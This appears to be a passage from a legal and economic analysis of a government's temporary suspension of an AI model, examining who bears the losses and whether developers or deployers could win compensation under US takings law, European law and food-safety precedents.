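The claims-handling firm's loss of $450,000 over 18 days averages $25,000 a day, but the daily loss would depend on how long the suspension lasted. In a two-hour outage, the employees would do something else and catch up in the evening, at almost no cost. If the model stayed off for several days, the backlog would become too large to clear and the firm would start losing $20,000 a day in profit. It would also have to decide whether to spend $90,000 on switching without knowing when the model would return, and the money would be wasted if the model came back the next morning. Fable 5's customers faced this choice in June 2026.

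Suppose the suspension continues and the replacement works from day 19, reducing the daily loss to $4,000. The next 18 days then cost $72,000, far less than the first 18, when the losses came mostly from confusion and delay. The later losses come mostly from clients who leave because they have their own deadlines to meet. If a client that brings in $1,500 of profit a day signs with a competitor for a year, the firm loses another $547,500, even if the original model returns the next day.

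The measurements support only the first part of this account. The third-day rebound in Wu's study is consistent with firms making up short delays, and the Italian studies are consistent with a loss that takes more than four days to appear. No study followed a suspension long enough to detect customers leaving.

### When many firms rely on the same model

If one claims handler loses its model, its clients can go elsewhere. The firm may lose heavily, but its clients are still served and a competitor gains the business, so the economy as a whole loses much less than the firm does. If every claims handler relies on the suspended model, the clients have nowhere better to go. Each firm keeps more of its clients, but policyholders everywhere wait longer for their money. All the firms also need temporary staff and access to rival models in the same week, and there may not be enough of either.

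Users already rely heavily on a few suppliers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together account for nearly 80 percent of language-model use, according to LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, a summary of research by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic. A second supplier may not help much if it runs on the same cloud platform as the first. Among outages in Wu's register for which developers gave a cause, 27 percent came from an upstream cloud service, but developers gave no cause in 95 percent of their reports.

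A precautionary suspension could also remove the substitutes. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that several other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If officials had accepted this and still considered the danger serious, consistency would have required them to suspend those models too, and customers would have lost their fallbacks on the same day.

### Losses that no invoice shows

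In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, as a product decision rather than a precaution. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a confidant. They had grown attached to the way GPT-4o talked to them, and GPT-5 didn't replace that. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. By the measures used so far, the users' loss would be close to zero, because they immediately got a newer model from the same company at the same price.

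*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a study of Reddit discussions during a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, also found emotional attachment alongside practical reliance. People who post about an outage are probably those who mind it most, so neither episode shows how common such feelings are. A subscription refund would not measure these feelings either, because subscribers might have been willing to pay more than the fee.

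Other hidden losses concern what people would have learned or shared. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the block, and that reviews, bug reports and discussions rose by 9.6 percent once ChatGPT returned. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. As a result, even investors who had never used ChatGPT had less information.

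## Must a government pay when it orders an AI system off?

A government that lawfully orders an AI system off will usually owe nothing, in the United States or in Europe. American courts treat a ban on selling or using something very differently from a seizure of it, and they have refused compensation for bans that lasted more than two years. A developer would have a serious claim only if the suspension lasted long enough to destroy most of the model's value, and its customers would have almost no claim no matter how long the suspension lasted.

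The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation that burdens property heavily enough can also count as a taking, known as a regulatory taking, even though the owner keeps the property. To receive compensation, an owner must show that it had property, that the order took it, and that the officials behind the order were acting with the government's authority. The Court of Federal Claims hears large claims against the federal government, and the Federal Circuit hears appeals.

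### What the developer owns

The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why trade secret law is often the only law that protects them. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical process. Patents cover only specific inventions, while AI progress comes mostly from better data, more computing power and know-how. Trade secret law protects valuable information as long as its owner keeps it secret, as a developer does with its weights when it only rents out access to the model.

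In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property, noting that an owner can transfer them or put them in a trust, much like land or goods. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on safety and environmental data that it had to submit to get its pesticides approved. It objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use the data when judging rivals' applications and disclose some of it to the public. Some scholars think the Court went too far. Kapczynski objects that companies can now use the Constitution to attack laws that make public what is in a cigarette or how much a drug costs.

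A suspension discloses nothing, however. On 13 June 2026 Anthropic still held the weights of Fable 5, and no rival had learned anything about them, but the company had lost the freedom to sell access. The Court gave that freedom little protection in *Monsanto*. It remarked that Monsanto could not have successfully challenged federal limits on marketing pesticides, because everyone must bear such burdens in return for doing business in a civilised community. A developer would therefore do better to argue that a ban had destroyed the value of its weights than that it had a right to sell access.

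### What a customer owns

A customer's main property is its contract with the developer. The biggest obstacle to a claim is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company below the market price. In October 1917, before the first delivery, the government requisitioned all the plate that Allegheny would make in 1918 and told it not to honour the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

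The Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had not taken it. The government had acquired steel, but not Omnia's right to buy it at the agreed price, so the contract was "not appropriated but ended". The Court feared that any other rule would make the government liable for an "appalling number" of contracts that its wartime orders had made impossible to perform. It also quoted an earlier decision that listed an embargo among the lawful measures that can make contracts worthless without creating a right to payment. An export control, such as the order against Fable 5, closely resembles an embargo.

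Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June 2026. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and asked the court to overturn the order. MLex mentions no claim for compensation. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion's programmers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order covered directly, and that Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

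Under *Omnia*, Legion could suffer all of that harm and still have no right to compensation. The Commerce Department dealt only with Anthropic, just as the government had dealt only with the steel company, and nobody else acquired Legion's right to use the model. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court had little left to undo.

### Why a ban is cheaper for the government than a seizure

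The government must pay when it seizes or occupies property, even if it later returns it. When it only restricts what owners may do with their property, courts weigh several factors and usually find that it owes nothing. *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), a Federal Circuit case about evictions, illustrates the difference with an earlier Supreme Court case about raisins. A federal order had required growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking. The Court accepted that the government could have limited production without a physical taking, even though such a limit might have cost the growers just as much.

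A government might therefore have to pay if it demanded a copy of a developer's weights for its own laboratory, but probably not if it ordered the model off. This gives a government with a tight budget some reason to prefer shutting the model off, even if testing a copy would have let customers keep working.

A ban can still be a taking if it leaves property with no economically beneficial use. The Supreme Court set this total-loss rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about an owner who could no longer build on his beachfront land. It is doubtful whether the rule covers anything except land. The Court warned in the same opinion that owners of other kinds of property should expect new commercial regulation to make it worthless sometimes. Musser describes a case in which two appeal judges struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their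 formulas. One judge thought the law had totally destroyed the companies' trade secrets. The other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land, and struck the law down on other grounds.

Temporary bans rarely meet the rule. The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners worked out how to protect the lake. The Court held that the moratorium did not require compensation, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002).

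The Court reasoned that land regains its value when a ban ends, so judges must consider the whole life of the property and not only the months of the ban. But it suggested that bans of more than a year deserve special scepticism.

### The three Penn Central factors

Courts judge most bans by the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They consider the economic impact on the owner, any interference with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action, with no set formula for combining these factors. A survey of more than 200 state court cases by Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative non-profit, found that owners almost always lose, according to Multifamily Dive.

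The economic loss has to be very large. In *Penn Central* the Court cited earlier cases in which owners received no compensation although their property had lost 75 percent or 87.5 percent of its value.

An AI developer has a better argument about expectations than most regulated companies. In *Monsanto*, the Court judged the company's expectations by the law in force when it submitted its data. Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised it, but not for data submitted after a 1978 law allowed disclosure. In June 2026, no export rule restricted access to models like Fable 5. The Trump administration had rescinded a rule that would have controlled the export of model weights, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

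The government could reply that Anthropic had foreseen such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, although he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. The next developer to face a suspension will find this argument even harder to rebut, because each suspension gives the industry notice that another could follow. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them, and Anthropic has since warned investors that this could happen.

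The character of the government's action could favour either side. The Supreme Court has said the Fifth Amendment exists to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public should share. The June order applied to one company, and Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities. But courts are least willing to order payment when officials are trying to prevent harm, which was the order's stated purpose.

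### Why precautionary orders usually go unpaid

This reluctance goes back at least to *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Kansas had banned the brewing of beer, which cut the value of Peter Mugler's brewery from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The Supreme Court held that a state does not take property when it forbids a use that lawmakers have declared harmful to public health, safety or morals.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars because the trees carried a fungus that ruined apples. The owners received $100 towards the cost of felling and nothing for the trees. The Court thought the state could sacrifice the cedars to save its more valuable orchards. It had already mentioned diseased cattle and buildings in the path of a fire in *Omnia*, as examples of property that officials may destroy without paying.

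These examples do not quite fit a precautionary suspension. Nobody doubted that the fungus ruined apples, whereas officials who suspend an AI system may be acting on a suspicion. But courts have not always required a danger before excusing the government from paying. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close, hoping to free equipment and skilled miners for copper and other metals needed for the war. The mines stayed shut until June 1945, although fewer miners than hoped moved to the other mines.

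The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the US Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because officials had never occupied or used the gold mines and the order was a reasonable way to deal with a wartime shortage. By contrast, the Court had made the government pay for taking possession of a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike. Justice Harlan dissented in the gold case and would have treated the closure as a temporary taking, because the order stopped the owners from mining altogether. Members of Congress introduced bills to compensate the owners from 1945 onwards, but Congress went no further than a 1952 law that let them sue after the normal deadline.

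Courts were also unsympathetic to businesses that had to close during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that the governor's closure order was not a taking, because it was temporary and protected lives. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a Mississippi tanning salon that had closed for about seven weeks. These closures resemble an AI suspension more than the older cases do. Officials closed all the salons because some might spread the disease, without knowing whether any particular one would.

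### The landlords who won

The most important decision in favour of owners also came out of the pandemic. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, barred landlords from evicting tenants who had not paid rent. The ban lasted nearly a year. A group of landlords sued for compensation in July 2021, and the next month the Supreme Court said the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. In 2024 the Federal Circuit ruled in *Darby* that the landlords had a valid claim for a physical taking, because the order had forced them to house people they could otherwise have removed.

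The government let its final deadline to seek Supreme Court review pass on 3 November 2025 (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). The case then returned to the Court of Federal Claims to decide what each landlord should get. In 2026 Multifamily Dive reported that the two sides were negotiating a settlement for roughly 1,800 landlords. A lawyer for the landlords expected the settlement to total about $1 billion and hoped to resolve the case that year. The dissenting judge in *Darby* had warned that the government's liability could exceed $50 billion.

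A precautionary order can therefore be expensive, but an AI developer could not easily use the landlords' argument. They won because the government had made them keep other people on their property, whereas a suspension makes a developer shut its customers out. The landlords also expressly declined to argue a regulatory taking, the claim a suspended developer would have to make. *Darby* would help a developer more if the government ordered it to keep serving customers it wanted to cut off.

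Courts disagree even about eviction bans. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won’t Be Taking on This Takings Case* describes a Ninth Circuit decision that conflicts with *Darby* and that the Supreme Court declined to review. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports that a federal judge in Seattle also rejected a claim over state and city bans.

### The trap in calling an order unlawful

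*Darby* matters to AI developers mainly for its ruling on unlawful orders. The government has to pay for a taking only if the act was "authorized". A developer that wants its model back on sale will naturally argue that the order exceeded the law. If that argument succeeds, the government can answer that the officials had no authority, so they were not acting for the government and it owes nothing.

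In *Darby*, the government spent months defending the eviction ban as lawful, then argued that it need not compensate landlords because the ban had been unlawful. The Federal Circuit objected that, under this argument, officials could occupy private property, fight the owner's attempts to remove them, and then refuse to pay because the occupation was unlawful. It held that an unlawful act still counts as authorized if officials were doing their normal job and applying a statute in good faith, unless Congress had clearly forbidden what they did.

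This rule may not last. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), the full Federal Circuit voted seven to three not to reconsider the case. Judge Dyk, who dissented, quoted eight Supreme Court cases from 1903 to 1974 to show that officials must have had actual legal authority. He had also warned that the risk of having to pay would discourage the government from adopting legitimate programmes. Judge Chen voted with the majority but considered both readings reasonable, and said that only the Supreme Court could settle the question. The government did not appeal, so the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

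Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the Commerce Department stretched its powers with the Fable 5 order. Export rules can treat a release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, but people who use Fable 5 only send prompts and get answers, and never see the weights. The department could reply that a rival can reproduce many of the model's abilities by training its own model on enough of those answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but doubted that remote use of a model is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

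Under *Darby*, a developer might be able to win that argument and still claim compensation, because applying export controls is the Commerce Department's ordinary work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department fairly regularly sends companies private letters imposing licence requirements, although this order was unprecedented in its breadth.

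Other arguments would damage a claim for money even under *Darby*. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which a law on emergency economic powers protects from government restriction. If a court decided that this law expressly forbade the order, the order would not be authorized. And if Anthropic proved that officials had acted to punish it, their actions would not have been in good faith.

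A company can first ask a court for an injunction blocking the order and seek money later. It generally cannot do both at once, because the Court of Federal Claims may not hear a claim while another court has a case pending on substantially the same facts. An injunction is also of little use against a short suspension, because it prevents further losses but does not repay past ones.

### Eighteen days and two years

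Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would earn its developer $2 billion, spread evenly over one year, before a successor replaced it. An 18-day suspension would cost the developer about $99 million, or 5 percent of the total. The loss would be smaller if customers moved to the developer's other models. A claim for compensation would almost certainly fail, since courts have refused to compensate owners who lost 75 percent.

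A two-year suspension starting at launch would be a much stronger case for payment. The bans on building at Lake Tahoe and on mining gold both lasted longer, and neither led to payment, but the land and gold did not become outdated, and the owners could build or dig afterwards. An AI model switched off for two years would return to a market full of better ones, and the developer would have lost nearly all of its $2 billion. The reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra*, that property regains its value when a ban ends, would not apply.

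The government could still argue that the court should compare the loss with the developer's whole business rather than one model. It could also point out that the developer had kept the weights and could use them to build a successor. The outcome might depend most on what investigators had found in the meantime. If they had confirmed the danger, the government could rely on *Mugler*. The developer would have its best chance if two years of testing had found very little evidence of danger, because the government would then struggle to keep defending the ban as a reasonable precaution.

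The claims-handling firm would probably get nothing in either case. It lost $450,000 in the first 18 days. If it kept losing $4,000 a day with a replacement model, it would have lost about $3.3 million in total after two years. A claim for either sum would fail under *Omnia*, because the order merely ended the firm's access.

Even a court willing to depart from *Omnia* would probably award the claims-handling firm much less than it lost. In *Darby*, the Federal Circuit recounted a 1925 case in which people whose land the government had taken could not recover for the resulting loss to their business, because compensation covers the value of the property itself. Omnia's contract was valuable because it fixed a price below the market. The claims-handling firm pays the normal price for its model, so its right to keep buying access is worth little, and nearly all of its loss is consequential.

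Congress could write different rules for AI. Musser recommends that AI laws include a procedure for claiming compensation, such as the arbitration scheme that the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. Musser is writing about laws that force companies to disclose secrets, but a law on suspensions could include the same kind of procedure.

### Europe

European courts start from a different text but usually reach a similar result. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects "possessions", a state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If the state only controls how the property is used, it must strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights, a test the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). The court considers compensation when it applies this test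 but does not always require it.

The court applied this approach in *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), after Swedish authorities withdrew a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol and the restaurant closed. It treated the withdrawal as a control of use and found that Sweden had not violated the company's property rights, although the financial consequences were serious. A suspended AI developer would probably face the same analysis. Customers would struggle to show they had a possession, because the court generally counts future income as a possession only once someone has earned it or has an enforceable right to it.

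The EU's own courts are reluctant to award compensation for losses caused by lawful acts. In *FIAMM v. Council and Commission* (2008), an Italian battery maker sought compensation after the United States imposed extra duties on its products in retaliation for EU rules on banana imports. The Court of Justice held that EU law, as it stood, did not make the EU liable for lawful legislation of this kind, and that a company has no property right in its market share. The judgment leaves some room for a claim where a measure intolerably impairs the very substance of a property right. It also concerned legislation, whereas an order against one AI system would be an administrative decision.

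Some national courts are more generous. In the *La Fleurette* case of 1938, France's highest administrative court ordered the state to compensate a dairy company after a new law banned its cream substitute. The court stressed that the product was not a danger to health, so a company would find it hard to rely on the case if officials had suspended its AI system as dangerous.

The EU's AI Act lets national authorities restrict, withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk. It also lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to do the same with that model. The Act contains no provision for compensating developers, deployers or users in either case. If the Commission finds a national measure unjustified, the country must withdraw it, but the Act does not require the country to pay for the losses the measure caused.

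## Who pays if the suspension was a mistake?

A business that loses money through a mistaken suspension usually bears the loss, even after officials concede there was no danger. American courts barely consider whether the officials were right. German courts ask whether officials acted properly on what they knew at the time, so most honest mistakes go uncompensated. Two British statutes provide for compensation for some mistakes without proof of fault, but ministers also have an emergency power over food without any such provision.

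Mistaken suspensions and unlawful ones lead to different complaints. Whether a suspension was a mistake is harder to judge than whether it was unlawful, because the answer depends on when the decision is assessed. As in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, a suspension that proves needless may still have been reasonable when it was ordered.

### The tomato warning of 2008

In late April 2008 Americans began falling ill with Salmonella Saintpaul, a rare strain of bacteria. The first reports came from New Mexico and Texas, and interviews with patients pointed to raw tomatoes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers in those two states in early June and extended the warning nationwide on 7 June. It withdrew the warning on 17 July, after investigators traced the outbreak to peppers from Mexico. By then tomatoes that had sold for $18 or $19 a box were rotting in the fields, according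 to Food Safety News' *German Court* (2015). Law360's *Judge Crushes Claim That FDA Warning Is Akin To A Taking* put the growers' lost revenue at more than $100 million.

Growers in Florida and Georgia argued that the FDA's warning had taken their property. They lost in *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015) because the FDA had only given information to consumers, who then stopped buying, and had never told the growers to stop selling. The Federal Circuit noted that any official warning affects demand, and it refused to find a taking without government coercion. Under this ruling, a government that only published its suspicions about an AI model would owe nothing, even if many customers left.

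The court distinguished a warning from an order not to sell, which closes the market to the seller entirely. The growers lost because the FDA had only issued a warning, so a developer under a suspension order would not face the same problem, though it would still have to meet the general tests for a taking. Proving that officials were wrong about the danger would not help the developer. The court called the FDA's accuracy "academic" because a taking depends on what the government did to the property.

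Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower, tried a negligence claim instead. The FDA's nationwide warning listed South Carolina among the places whose tomatoes had no link to the outbreak, but news reports and FDA officials' comments on the outbreak left the list out. Seaside put its loss at $15,036,293.95. It complained that the FDA had tested no tomatoes before issuing the warning, and that no tomato in the United States ever tested positive for the strain.

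The federal government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but keeps the government immune for discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve judgement and that officials could base on public policy. In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America* (2016), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first looked for a law or policy that required the FDA to take a specific course of action, and found only guidance full of words such as "may" and "should". It then held that a contamination warning is plainly the kind of decision that involves policy. That ended the case after three years and more than 25,000 pages of government documents. Because the immunity applies even if officials abused their discretion, no court decided whether the FDA had been careless.

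The judges feared putting the agency "between a rock and a hard place", because growers would sue if it warned too early and patients would sue if it warned too late. This is a good reason to protect a difficult scientific judgement made in a hurry, but a weaker one to protect officials who forgot to tell reporters which tomatoes were safe, since that omission had little to do with scientific uncertainty. The US Supreme Court declined to hear either case, in *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2016) and *Seaside Farm, Inc., Petitioner v. United States* (2017).

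A suspended AI developer would face the same immunity unless Congress had left officials no choice on some point. If a statute required the government to test a model before suspending it, and officials skipped the test, the first step of the analysis would favour the developer. Customers face a further obstacle because the Act also excludes claims for interference with contract rights, and a suspension can fairly be described as interfering with a deployer's contract rights. The government also raised this exclusion against Seaside, but the court did not need to rule on it.

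### The cucumber warning of 2011

In May 2011 northern Germany suffered an outbreak of a deadly strain of E. coli. Hamburg's health senator, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, announced that a laboratory had found E. coli of the dangerous type on cucumbers from Spain. The cucumbers did carry these bacteria, but not the strain that was killing people. Investigators eventually traced the infections to fenugreek sprouts. The outbreak made 4,075 people ill and killed 50, according to Food Safety News, which put Spanish cucumber growers' losses at perhaps $200 million a week.

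Hamburg had named two Spanish suppliers. The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011) reported that one of them, Frunet, a cooperative in Málaga, sued the city in November 2011. Frunet sought about €2.3 million. In October 2015 a Hamburg court held the city liable in principle, without setting the amount. FreshPlaza's *City of Hamburg sentenced to pay damages* reported that Prüfer-Storcks immediately announced an appeal. The parties settled about six years after the outbreak. Hamburg said it would pay each company a mid-six-figure sum, and Frunet agreed to bear most of the costs of the main proceedings. If the payment was €500,000, Frunet recovered about 22 percent of its claim before costs.

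Part of the gap arose because Hamburg had to pay only for the extra damage from naming the two companies, a limit that HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis* explains. Frunet would have lost a great deal anyway, because shoppers were avoiding all cucumbers. A Frunet trader told HortiDaily that separating the two kinds of loss had been very difficult. An AI developer could face the same argument if officials named its model during a wider scare that was already driving customers away from AI.

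Vegetable growers who sued over the federal government's warning got nothing. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the country's public health institute had advised people not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or lettuce, particularly in northern Germany. According to the BfR, a Berlin court dismissed two claims because the severity of the outbreak justified the advice and the institutions had been open about what they did not know. The growers withdrew their appeals after the higher court indicated that it agreed.

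The federal advice was as wrong about cucumbers as Hamburg's announcement, so error alone cannot explain why only Hamburg paid. The federal institutions had named types of vegetable and admitted uncertainty, whereas Hamburg had named companies based on an incomplete laboratory result. The case is a weak precedent because Hamburg settled before its appeal was decided, but it suggests that officials take a greater legal risk when they name a supplier before finishing the test needed to confirm their suspicion.

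The European Union paid most of the growers who received money, although it had not made the mistake and did not admit to owing anything. On 17 June, three weeks after the first press reports, the European Commission set up emergency payments for growers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuce, sweet peppers and courgettes. The payments covered produce withdrawn from sale or left unharvested between 26 May and 30 June. The main rate for cucumbers was €24 per 100 kg. Growers had to apply by 11 July and confirm that they had not received insurance money for the same loss. National authorities had to pay them by 15 October.

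The money covered only part of the damage. Eurasia Review's *EU Approves EUR210 Mln Aid For European Farmers Affected By E.Coli Crisis* reported that the scheme would pay at most half of the usual June price. The rules did not cover lower prices for the vegetables growers did sell, or customers who never came back. If claims had exceeded the budget, the Commission would have cut every payment by the same proportion. Instead it raised the ceiling from €210 million to €227 million, saying the crisis had been worse than expected (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 768/2011* (2011)). That covered the requests of all 22 countries that applied, and Spain received almost €71 million, according to Agence Europe's *E.coli* (2011).

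The growers in this scheme waited months for partial payment, while Frunet waited six years. The growers also did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. But unsold cucumbers are easy to count, and the EU already had a farm budget and producer organisations through which to pay. A government that wanted to compensate deployers for an AI suspension in the same way would first have to decide what to count as a loss. For the claims-handling firm, it might be unprocessed claims, but many deployers would have nothing so easy to measure.

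### What officials could have known

Germany's highest civil court considered the problem of hindsight in *III ZR 24/23* (2024), a case about a Bavarian sausage maker. In March 2016 inspectors found listeria in one of the company's bacon products at 1,900 times the usual legal limit. Listeria is a bacterium that can kill newborns and people with weak immune systems. Two months later genetic analysis linked the bacteria to an outbreak that had made more than 75 people ill since 2012. On 27 May tests found small amounts of listeria in five more products. That evening the Bavarian government warned the public against all the company's ham and sausages, and the local authority ordered a full recall and barred further sales from the factory. The company was insolvent by September.

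Some of the sausages were harmless because the company had pasteurised them a second time inside their packaging, which kills listeria. The insolvency administrator sued Bavaria for about €10.7 million, arguing that the warning should have excluded these products. An appeal court in Munich largely agreed. It held that officials should have asked about such products before issuing the warning, and that the state should pay two-thirds of the resulting loss. The company had to bear the remaining third because it was also at fault: its managing director could have told officials about the safe sausages and did not.

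The highest court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that ruling in December 2024 and sent the case back to Munich. It held that a food company has a duty to cooperate with the authorities, including by telling them which of its products are safe. Officials had inspected the factory and seen no sign of the second pasteurisation, and they did not have to search for it. In the court's view, an official cannot be blamed for missing something that careful examination would not have revealed at the time.

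Under the ruling, if officials suspended all of a developer's models because of a flaw in one, the developer could not stay silent and claim later for the models that lacked the flaw. It would have to explain the difference straight away, preferably with test results. This seems fair, since a developer knows its own models far better than officials do. It is harder on a deployer, which may know that its own use is harmless but has no part in the discussions between the developer and officials.

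### British statutes that promise compensation

In two situations, British law bases compensation on the outcome and makes an authority pay without proof that anyone was careless. Section 12 of the Food Safety Act 1990 lets a local food officer serve a notice closing a business at once if it poses an imminent risk to health. The authority must then compensate the owner for any loss from complying, unless it applies to a magistrates' court within three days and persuades the court that the risk existed when the officer served the notice. If the parties disagree about the amount, an arbitrator decides.

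The authority can therefore act first, but it must quickly justify its action to a court or pay compensation. The rule leaves a gap, however, because the owner has no claim under the section once the court has accepted that the risk existed, even if a laboratory shows a month later that it did not.

Section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is more generous. It lets a local authority serve a notice stopping the sale of goods for up to six months if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they break a safety rule. If the goods broke no such rule, the authority must compensate anyone with an interest in them for loss the notice caused, even if its suspicion was reasonable. The exception is a person whose own neglect or default prompted the notice.

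The test under section 14 is whether the goods broke a rule, which is much easier to settle than whether they were dangerous. Nobody can prove that a toy will never hurt a child, but a laboratory can check whether its paint contains more lead than the regulations allow. AI has few safety rules that precise. If lawmakers copied section 14 without writing such rules, almost no suspended model would have broken a rule, and the state would pay even where the danger was real.

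Both sections were written for physical businesses and products, so a model that customers reach over the internet would need its own law.

The Eastside Cheese case showed that the food statute's promises could be avoided. In May 1998 a 12-year-old boy in the west of England suffered kidney failure after eating cheese that contained E. coli O157, made by a Somerset farmer named Duckett. Some of Duckett's cheese went to James Aldridge of the Eastside Cheese Company in Surrey, who smoked and matured it. The health minister, Tessa Jowell, told Parliament that 10 of about 200 samples of Duckett's cheese contained the bacteria, and compared eating it to playing Russian roulette (Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, 1998).

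Local officers had first detained Aldridge's cheese under section 9 of the Food Safety Act, which requires the authority to pay for any fall in the food's value if officers later release it or a magistrate refuses to condemn it. The next day Jowell signed an emergency control order for the whole country under section 13, the first such order since Parliament had passed the Act. Section 13 does not provide for compensation. Paul Tyler, the MP who opened the debate, said that Aldridge's tests on his entire stock had found no E. coli, and that a business worth £200,000 was now worth nothing.

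Aldridge at first held the cheese back voluntarily. According to Tyler, somebody then advised him unofficially to threaten to sell it, so that the council would have to use section 9 and he could claim compensation. Jowell confirmed part of the problem when she told the House that compensation under section 9 arises only if the owner contests the official action. Because Duckett had surrendered his cheese, he had nothing to claim and was worse off than a trader who had refused to cooperate.

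The High Court ruled in November 1998 that the emergency order was disproportionate, because section 9 would have protected the public and preserved the right to compensation. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 1999, saying that courts should be slow to interfere when a responsible decision-maker has had to assess complicated scientific evidence. In 2001 the government confirmed in Hansard that Aldridge was owed nothing. Investigators had found several possible sources at Duckett's dairy and could not tell when the contamination had started or stopped, so the only way to prove a batch safe was to destroy it in testing.

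Nobody knows, therefore, whether the order was a mistake in the case of Aldridge's cheese. His negative results could not rule out contamination, because bacteria are unevenly spread and a sample can miss them. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness, since a tester who finds no way around a model's safeguards has not shown that none exists. In such cases, who pays may depend on who has the burden of proof. A developer that has to prove its model was safe will usually lose, but it will often win if the authority has to prove that the model was dangerous.

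### Germany's three-month reactor shutdown

The best-documented unlawful suspension of a large industrial system took place in Germany after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and the states agreed to switch off the country's seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed their safety. On 18 March the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop its Biblis A reactor and not to restart Biblis B, which was already down for maintenance.

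RWE challenged the order on 1 April. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful for two main reasons. The environment ministry had not given RWE a hearing, although it had time for one. It had also failed to show that the plant met the conditions for a shutdown under the Atomic Energy Act, which requires an unlawful state of affairs or a possible danger from the plant itself. An accident in Japan did not establish either condition, and a tsunami like the one there could not happen on the Rhine. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December.

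The ruling did not depend on whether Biblis was safe. If the ministry had listened to RWE and identified a particular weakness in the reactors, it might have been entitled to order the same shutdown. The ruling itself also brought RWE no money. In 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the federal government for €235 million under Germany's official liability rules, which require the state to pay for losses its officials cause by wrongfully breaching a duty to the person harmed.

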